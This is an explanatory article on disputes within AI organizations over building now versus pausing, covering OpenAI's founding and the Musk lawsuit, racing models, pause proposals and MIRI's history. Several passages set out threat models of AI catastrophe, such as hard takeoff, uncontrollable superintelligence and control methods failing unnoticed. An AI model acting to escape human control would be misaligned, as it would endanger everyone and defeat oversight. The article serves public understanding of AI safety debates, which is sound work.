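# How AI organizations handled internal splits between building now and waiting

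## What the two sides disagreed about

Since about 2000, people who set out to build advanced artificial intelligence have repeatedly disagreed about whether to build the next system or wait. These disputes have often involved the same few organizations: DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Some disputes ended in a change of plan, while others led to resignations, a lawsuit or a rival company.

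In early 2018, Elon Musk and OpenAI's safety researchers disagreed about the risks of moving faster at a meeting of nearly the whole staff. Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, was leaving its board and took questions from the 50 or 60 employees present. Joshua Achiam, then a young safety researcher, described the meeting under oath in May 2026, according to a courtroom report by Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. Achiam said Musk told them that his car company, Tesla, would speed up its own AI work, that OpenAI was not overtaking DeepMind, and that he wanted to go his own way and move faster. Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that a race was an "unsafe proposition" because nobody yet knew how to make the technology safe. He testified that Musk got defensive and called him a "jackass".

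Musk remembers it differently. He testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass" but had not called anyone a jackass, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial as it happened. Achiam testified for OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and conceded on cross-examination that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million.

The build-now side is whoever wants to start, continue, speed up or release the work in question, and the waiting side is whoever wants to delay, withhold or stop it. A person's side in one dispute is a poor guide to their view of AI in general. Achiam argued for caution while working at a company whose purpose was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Musk wanted speed in 2018 but signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause. He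 incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month, according to the chronology in R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*. He later testified that he had signed the letter because "it seemed like a good idea".

Much of the worry among people who favored waiting was about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. They worried more about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. People who favored building now could take both problems seriously too. Musk, for example, was in a hurry in 2018 partly because he feared what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first. This is a version of the race argument, which holds that a less careful developer will build the system anyway.

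### Four things a group can wait on

A training run is a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well at some task. For GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, the task was to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The training run ends before the public sees the model, and whether to release it is a separate decision. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time, so which models count as frontier changes as new ones appear.

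A group can therefore hold back at several points, and people often want to wait at one of them and press on at another.

- Starting a programme: Achiam warned Musk against opening a new race from Tesla, and stayed at OpenAI, which was already building.
- Training the next model: The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 letter, wanted no training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months, but explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research and products already on the market could carry on.
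- Releasing a finished model: In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the trained GPT-2 for fear of malicious use and published a much smaller version.
- Publishing the method: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to build AGI but told Musk in an early email that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

A developer who trains a model but withholds it has already spent the money and still has a model that a thief could steal or a colleague could misuse. Declining to train the model avoids both the expense and these risks. A delay in release can also be short. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after the first announcement, as the last step of a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps while watching for misuse.

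The distinction between training a system and releasing it mattered from OpenAI's first weeks. In November 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI published the email in December 2024 in a reply to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024). As Altman described the rule, the board could have kept a dangerous system off the market but would have had no special say over whether researchers trained it.

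### Why scale made the question expensive

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models, had become so important. A laboratory can use compute to run one big experiment or many small ones in parallel, and he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. A large cluster of machines had once helped only with running many small experiments, so a university group could still compete with Google. By 2017 engineers could combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation) to run an experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle in similar time. As a result, the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

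A month later he wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He argued that when a run takes longer, researchers lose track of their thinking between attempts, and when it takes less time, they use a bigger model, so faster hardware lets a group make discoveries it otherwise couldn't. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year, with spending to rise exponentially after that. He thought less than $10 billion in hardware might be enough for AGI.

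Donations were unlikely to cover OpenAI's costs. In a March 2024 post about the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) put Musk's donations at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million, while its leaders had come to expect that they would need "billions of dollars per year". In 2017 they and Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise that money, but they disagreed about who would own and control the company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, control of the first board and to be chief executive, and when the others refused, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left in February 2018, and a year later OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit.

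People who provide capital want something in return, and it may have little to do with AI. Greg Brockman, another co-founder and OpenAI's president, testified that Musk had spoken of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars and thought control of OpenAI could help him raise it. Brockman had his own interests too. A Local News Matters round-up of the trial reported his testimony that the mission came first alongside journal notes in which he considered how to get a billion dollars for himself. Once a laboratory has promised investors a share of its future income, every month of waiting costs them money, and they may sit on its board or own the computers it uses.

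### Formal and practical power

A person with the right to make a decision may still need other people's cooperation. The economists Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They trace real authority to information, so a superior who knows less than a subordinate may keep the right to decide but lose much of the control. This applies fairly directly to an AI laboratory, since directors who vote on a release mostly depend on the researchers to tell them what the model can do.

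Besides information, money, computers and labour can give people practical power if the organization cannot do without them. During the 2017 talks Musk could not make himself chief executive of the new company, but he could stop funding OpenAI, and by OpenAI's account he did. The investor Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs, which took away much of Musk's leverage. When OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, 738 of 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days. Supplying computers can give similar leverage. In May 2026, three months after Musk called Anthropic "evil", Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs from his rocket company, SpaceX, which now provides part of its compute.

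### Exit and voice

A group member who disagrees but lacks the formal power to decide has broadly two options: to leave, or to stay and try to improve things by speaking up. The economist Albert Hirschman named these exit and voice. Achiam used voice in 2018, and Musk chose exit.

Hirschman argued that the threat of exit strengthens voice, because people listen harder to a complaint when the person complaining could leave. In November 2023, OpenAI staff who had threatened to leave got their chief executive back without having to go. But actual exit can weaken voice, because the people most ready to object are often the first to leave, and those who remain may find the next argument harder to win.

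Hirschman was thinking partly of dissatisfied customers, who can switch to another supplier, but a dissatisfied AI researcher can start a competing company. Musk founded xAI, Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence Inc. A departure over safety may therefore add another AI developer. Other people leave and then speak out. In September 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported on a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and who warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed.

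### How far to trust the accounts

People who leave an organization usually explain why they were right to go. The company's history is written by those who won the internal dispute, and litigants publish whatever helps their case. People who lost the argument and stayed are the hardest to hear from, because they may have a job and shares to protect, or a contract that forbids criticism.

Much of the OpenAI material comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose for profit. The defendants answered that he was seeking an advantage for xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children, while Musk's lawyers used the testimony of three former OpenAI figures, including Sutskever, to attack Altman's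 honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". No court has ruled on whose history is right, because the jurors found after two hours that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

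Emails from the time are better evidence than memory, because nobody writing in 2017 was preparing for a lawsuit filed in 2024. But the public sees them through the parties to that lawsuit, who chose what to highlight and blacked out some passages. The emails also show that "fast against slow" describes some of the quarrels poorly. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* covers one such quarrel from 2017. Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's terms and told him that the proposed company would leave him free to become a "dictator". Musk called this "the final straw", and an associate of his reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the two men. Everyone in that exchange wanted to build AGI rather than wait, and they were fighting over control and trust.

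### The episodes in order

Most of the dates up to May 2026 follow R&D World.

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute to build advanced AI; he later turns to the question of how to make it safe.
- September 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind and agrees to a safety council, which meets once.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
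- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- February to November 2019: OpenAI withholds GPT-2, then releases it in stages.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues from OpenAI found Anthropic.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a six-month pause.
- July 2023: OpenAI sets up a "Superalignment" team and promises it a share of the company's compute.
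- September 2023: Anthropic publishes a safety framework, a written policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards or a halt.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team, and a dispute over its exit contracts becomes public.
- June 2024: Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a letter of warning, which Burga (2024) covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*.
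- Mid-2024: Sutskever founds Safe Superintelligence Inc.
- May 2026: Musk loses his lawsuit against OpenAI.
- Early September 2026: OpenAI appeals for someone to slow the race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.
- Mid-September 2026: Altman and Musk back a call by Amodei for a slowdown, the subject of Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
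- November 2026: Altman and Brockman propose that laboratories agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

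## The arguments for building and for waiting

Most people on both sides think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. OpenAI promised in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) to "operate as if these risks are existential". Anthropic concedes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013) expects human extinction by default and wants AI development to stop altogether until someone has solved alignment. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a careful developer makes catastrophe less likely by joining in or continuing.

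### Others will build it anyway

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays Anthropic's remark that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by an AI company, adds an economic reason. It argues that safety takes money and time, because a careful company has to monitor its training runs and sometimes delay them. It says only a company with a lead can spare both, so if the leaders paused, the trailing firms would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

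In late 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in more detail against what he called SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to the summary in Mowshowitz's critical response, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he sees much of the remaining hope in having companies that worry about alignment at the front, and persuading them to stop alone would give up that hope. His second choice, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. Mowshowitz grants that a global pause may well fail, and calls this Alexander's best point, but he expects moderate forms of stopping and speaking out to help even then.

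Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the plan is effectively the same as that of people who openly want their own side to dominate. Both groups believe they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. Almost any developer can believe this about itself, so the belief is weak evidence that the developer should win.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. It argues that winning is worth less than racers suppose, since a hurried winner may lose control of its own system, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, racing isn't in a country's own interest, even leaving aside everyone else's.

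The race argument doesn't fit one kind of pause very well. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody follows. The company would lose some time but wouldn't leave the field. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

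How much time a company can lose depends on its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare. The American lead over China seems longer. In the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a commenter pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, reached a score on one capability index that an American model had first passed on April 23. So American companies that slowed down together might have about six months before China caught up, while one that slowed down alone might have a few weeks.

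### A model of the race

If rivals do respond to one another, adding a laboratory may change how everyone behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

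A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, so a team gains little by cutting corners, but when µ is small a team can easily win by taking risks.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth safety × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which gives

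safety = µ / (e × n)

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while with five teams it is still 60%.

Knowing about capabilities tends to increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams gamble. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% without this knowledge and 67% in either of these cases. More teams usually mean more danger, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to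 be a weak team that gambled. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a 3% risk with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

Apart from that exception, the model supports the waiting side's complaint that another laboratory adds another competitor to the race. But it can't settle whether a careful laboratory should join, because Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same preferences, which leaves out a founder who wants to build more carefully than the others. The model also leaves out the passage of time, so no team can start later or use a delay to learn something. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

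*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) briefly reviews other racing models that support some of this. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms find it harder to maintain a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities. The finding that ignorance is safer can still hold, because it addresses a different question. Ignorance may make a team more careful when it chooses its precautions once, but also make it harder for two firms to keep a bargain over time.

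*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. No real laboratory was at stake, but the result suggests that even a cautious person might behave differently when behind.

### Techniques and staff spread

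A new laboratory can also speed up its rivals by showing them what works. According to Anthropic, several of its future founders developed scaling laws in 2019, which showed that developers could predictably improve a model by making it larger and training it on more data. The same team then led the work on GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the 2026 case for a conditional pause, took a memo on the benefits of scaling language models from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, and that DeepMind later put more resources into such models because of GPT-3.

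Anthropic generally doesn't publish research whose purpose is to make models more capable, but safety research can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to train a model, makes a chatbot better behaved and also much easier to sell. In *Core views*, Anthropic acknowledged a long argument over whether this "really" was safety research and said that it was, because later safety methods built on it. OpenAI went further and called separating safety from capability a false dichotomy. If that's right, a laboratory can hardly share its safety research without also revealing ways to make models more capable. It also can't stop its staff from changing jobs and taking what they know with them.

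### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for working on the largest models:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and model behavior change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

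The company added that renting access to somebody else's model wasn't enough, since some of the research requires developing the system in-house. It also acknowledged the danger that its own safety-minded research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

OpenAI likewise said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. But in the LessWrong forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader asked what this work was.

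Both sides can draw on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he's right, people who wanted to learn about dangerous AI had to build something stronger first. But it also follows that the frontier models of 2023 taught safety researchers less than *Core views* suggested they would.

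By September 2026 Amodei thought that current models were an almost endless source of insight, and that another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This makes the need for frontier models an argument for waiting, at least before the next training run, because a company that already has a very capable model can study it without making a stronger one. Irving wants the idle training staff to do roughly that.

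### A careful leader can set norms and influence law

Amodei (2026) calls this the "race to the top" and explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he thinks it works. When a candidate picks Anthropic over other companies because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell those companies why. After a few such conversations, the companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can apply similar pressure. He says the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

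CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, concedes that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But the recruiting story is only Amodei's recollection, and it doesn't show how much the other companies changed or whether they would keep a practice if it meant giving up a product launch.

A laboratory needs income to stay at the front, and those who favor waiting worry about how that income will change it. Matuschak complains in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, that the document doesn't discuss incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees will all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. By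 then, Anthropic was describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

Alexander, who later argued against stopping unilaterally, made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2023. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* he imagined an oil company that doesn't regret its past drilling, keeps drilling, and promises to handle climate change superbly someday. He wondered whether profits would lead even honest managers to wait for a final proof of crisis that never comes.

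The companies answer that they anticipated this. In 2023 OpenAI pointed to a cap on its investors' returns and to a nonprofit that could override commercial interests. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. A sacrifice that outsiders can check is better evidence than a promise, but it doesn't show what the company would do if the stakes were much higher.

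### Delay has costs of its own

OpenAI argued in 2023 that the world would adapt better to a series of gradually stronger systems than to one sudden arrival. People could try the technology and governments could regulate it while mistakes still did fairly little harm. A long delay might prevent this gradual adaptation by creating what AI researchers call a compute overhang. If research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, developers would resume with a great deal of unused processing power, and the first systems might improve very abruptly. One reader of OpenAI's statement suggested that a small cluster or even a laptop might be enough to run such a system. For this reason, many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly.

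Other readers were suspicious. One said that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making it harder for companies to coordinate, even though easier coordination was supposed to be one of the advantages of an early arrival. Another asked why anyone who feared an overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman had since tried to do. The argument also depends on chips continuing to accumulate during the pause. An agreement that limited chips as well as research would avoid much of the overhang, but it would be harder to get.

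Delay would also allow the number of rivals to grow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause anyway, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

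One argument for building now is that delay could come too late for people who are already ill. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of waiting can accept that AI has such benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings, and his colleague Thomas Larsen wanted to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Since extinction would permanently eliminate benefits that a delay would only postpone, the case for waiting depends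 heavily on how much each extra year reduces the risk.

### Nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence

In May 2026 MIRI (2026) restated its view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On this view, a careful company can do little to reduce the risk, because good habits don't help if nobody knows what to do.

Developers have plans of a sort. OpenAI planned to use AI to help people supervise stronger AI. In a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with this approach, which they described as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". But they strongly praised OpenAI for publishing its plan, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs.

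*Core views* later described three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, disaster is plausible, but a lot of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and warn others. The company called its approach a portfolio and said it would act as though the pessimistic case might be true. It also conceded that the pessimistic case could look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, which means the warning might come too late.

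By November 2026 Amodei was saying that with the right choices the risks could become "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe safe AI was possible. Lifland answered that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does their job. MIRI can point to two decades of work on alignment that it now regards as a failure. But much of that work was mathematics done without powerful models to test, so its failure is weaker evidence about the experimental approach Anthropic favors.

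### A private company lacks the standing to take the risk for everyone

Even a company that is right about the odds would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. OpenAI accepted something like this in 2023, when it called for public consultation on major decisions and said that humanity should determine its own future. Amodei wrote in 2026 that society must have a say. Karpf asks why the public should then let the industry regulate itself.

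*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies a statistical argument, the "unilateralist's curse", to the decision to build. Suppose ten groups each estimate honestly whether a system is safe to build, and any one of them can go ahead. The group with the most optimistic estimate will build it, even if the other nine are right to hold back. This problem remains even when every group has good intentions, and it gets worse as the number of groups rises.

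Those who favor building now reply that not building doesn't get anyone's consent either, since a rival may build the system without asking. This is a fair objection to stopping and doing nothing else, but it is less persuasive against stopping while asking a government to decide for everyone.

### When joining lowers the risk

Several of these arguments fit into one inequality. Let r_others be the chance of catastrophe if the existing developers' practices decide the outcome, and r_self the chance if the new laboratory's practices do. Let s be the chance that the new laboratory's practices turn out to be decisive, and a the risk it adds by speeding up the race. Joining lowers the total risk only if

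s × (r_others − r_self) > a

As an illustration with invented numbers, take s = 25%, r_others = 20%, r_self = 10% and a = 3 percentage points. The new laboratory's care is worth 25% of 10 points, or 2.5 points, and its speed costs 3. Risk goes from 20% to 20.5%, so a group that is twice as careful as its rivals has still made things slightly worse. Fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| What changes in the invented example | Risk if the laboratory joins (20% if it stays out) |
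|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% |
| s is 40% instead of 25% | 19% |
| a is 2 points instead of 3 | 19.5% |
| r_self is 5% instead of 10% | 19.25% |
| r_self drifts up to 15% under commercial pressure | 21.75% |
| Rivals copy some practices, so their risk falls to 19% | 19.75% |

With the other numbers fixed, joining breaks even when s is 30%, a is 2.5 points or r_self is 8%. The last row drops the basic inequality's assumption that rivals' behavior stays constant. Persuading everyone else to be one point safer is enough to change the answer, which shows why Amodei's race to the top matters so much to his case.

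MIRI would use quite different numbers. If catastrophe is 95% likely when others build AI and 93% likely when the careful laboratory does, its care lowers the risk by only half a percentage point at s = 25%, and even a small speed-up outweighs that benefit. The laboratory's care also makes little difference if AI is nearly safe whoever builds it. The careful laboratory does the most good between these extremes, where Anthropic said in 2023 that its research was most likely to matter.

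### The factual questions

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a sick person's lost years against a risk to everyone. But much of it comes down to questions that events could help to answer:

- When one developer holds back, do its rivals slow down, carry on or speed up?
- Does a new laboratory make the whole field faster, or does it mostly draw staff and money away from work that would have happened anyway?
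- How long do leads last, and do leaders spend them on safety?
- Do competitors copy a careful company's practices, and keep them when they become expensive?
- Does the careful company stay careful as its income and its obligations to investors grow?
- Do methods that control today's models keep working on much stronger ones?
- If they stopped working, would the developers notice in time, and would anyone with the power to order a halt do so?
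- Does a pause lead to a sharper jump afterwards, or do researchers use the time to make the next system safer?
- Can governments, including China's, check that everyone is keeping to a joint slowdown?

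## Small research groups that changed course or divided

The Singularity Institute (now MIRI), EleutherAI and Epoch AI had no product to sell and no investors to repay when their members disagreed about building AI. The Institute set out to create AI itself, EleutherAI openly reproduced other people's language models, and Epoch mostly measured the large companies' work.

### The Singularity Institute stops before it starts

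Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to MIRI, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, waiting would only postpone the benefits.

MIRI dates its turn to safety to around 2003, but the change seems to have come in stages. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on the early tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean roughly what people now call aligned. He published a long document on Friendly AI in 2001, and that July the Institute began developing a programming language, Flare, to help create the AI. So he had already noticed a safety problem but was still trying to build the AI.

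In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at his proposals from 1997 and seeing what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had always claimed to allow for the risk of a basic mistake, and had argued carefully for accepting it, without really believing that the mistake could kill him. He also saw that he was "not being graded on a curve", so even the best project in the field could end in disaster. He decided not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

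Fear of embarrassment had also kept Yudkowsky from stopping sooner. Other AGI researchers respected people who had code, or who said they would write some once they had funding, and researchers who admitted they weren't ready lost status at once. He wrote the essay from memory six years later, but the Institute did cancel Flare in 2003. It still hoped to build something eventually, and in April of that year Yudkowsky was looking for "extremely bright programmers".

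Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments under the essay. He thought anyone trying to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

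### Goertzel's objection

The Institute did later fund some AI development. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, its director of research. In 2008 OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, started with a grant from the Institute and a large body of Novamente's code. The arrangement depended on the executive director, Tyler Emerson. After Emerson left in early 2009, his successor Michael Vassar let OpenCog drop out of the Institute's plans, and Goertzel gave up his title in 2010. He stayed as an adviser and wrote that OpenCog was the only research he had directed there.

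The disagreement became much sharper in public. When Goertzel blogged about OpenCog in 2010, readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped it would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered them that October. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from things he had heard:

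- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
- Once an AI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless its design was provably friendly, the AI that comes out of a hard takeoff will probably not respect people's right to exist.

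Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He wrote that human values have changed greatly over history, which suggests they are fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that level to be gradual.

He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. It would rest on current physics, which may be revised, and would require turning "safe" into an exact mathematical goal. He suspected that any generally intelligent system running on affordable hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

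Goertzel's alternative was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide together whether to continue or pause. Anthropic later made a quite similar case for studying frontier models. Goertzel thought that the greater danger was nasty people misusing early systems, and that refusing to build a technology that could cure diseases would amount to "killing my grandma".

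In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Ben Goertzel*, one reader said Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. The main worry, according to the reader, was that programmers would fail to put roughly human values into a machine because they underestimate how complex those values are. Goertzel's reply doesn't resolve that worry, since values that are robust in people may still be hard to write down. Neither side seems to have persuaded the other. In January 2012 the Institute's next director opened the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) by listing what he and Goertzel agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course.

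### MIRI keeps its research private, then asks for a halt

From 2013 the Institute, now called MIRI, concentrated on mathematics. By 2018 it had to consider whether its safety research might help people build AI faster. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, its director Nate Soares announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares described the goal as "deconfusion", the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense, and he used two comparisons to explain why publishing the work could be dangerous. Interval arithmetic tracks the upper and lower bounds of a calculation. It makes errors visible without making computers faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory isn't enough to make a computer recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that are. MIRI couldn't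 tell in advance which of the two its ideas would resemble.

Soares also gave a psychological reason for secrecy. Researchers who worried about where an idea might lead tended to shy away from having it, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms. He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit staff, get useful criticism and raise money. He said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, before better funding allowed it to accept them.

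In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Outsiders hadn't seen most of the work, so they couldn't check this verdict or the earlier optimism. They also can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything useful from the companies building AI.

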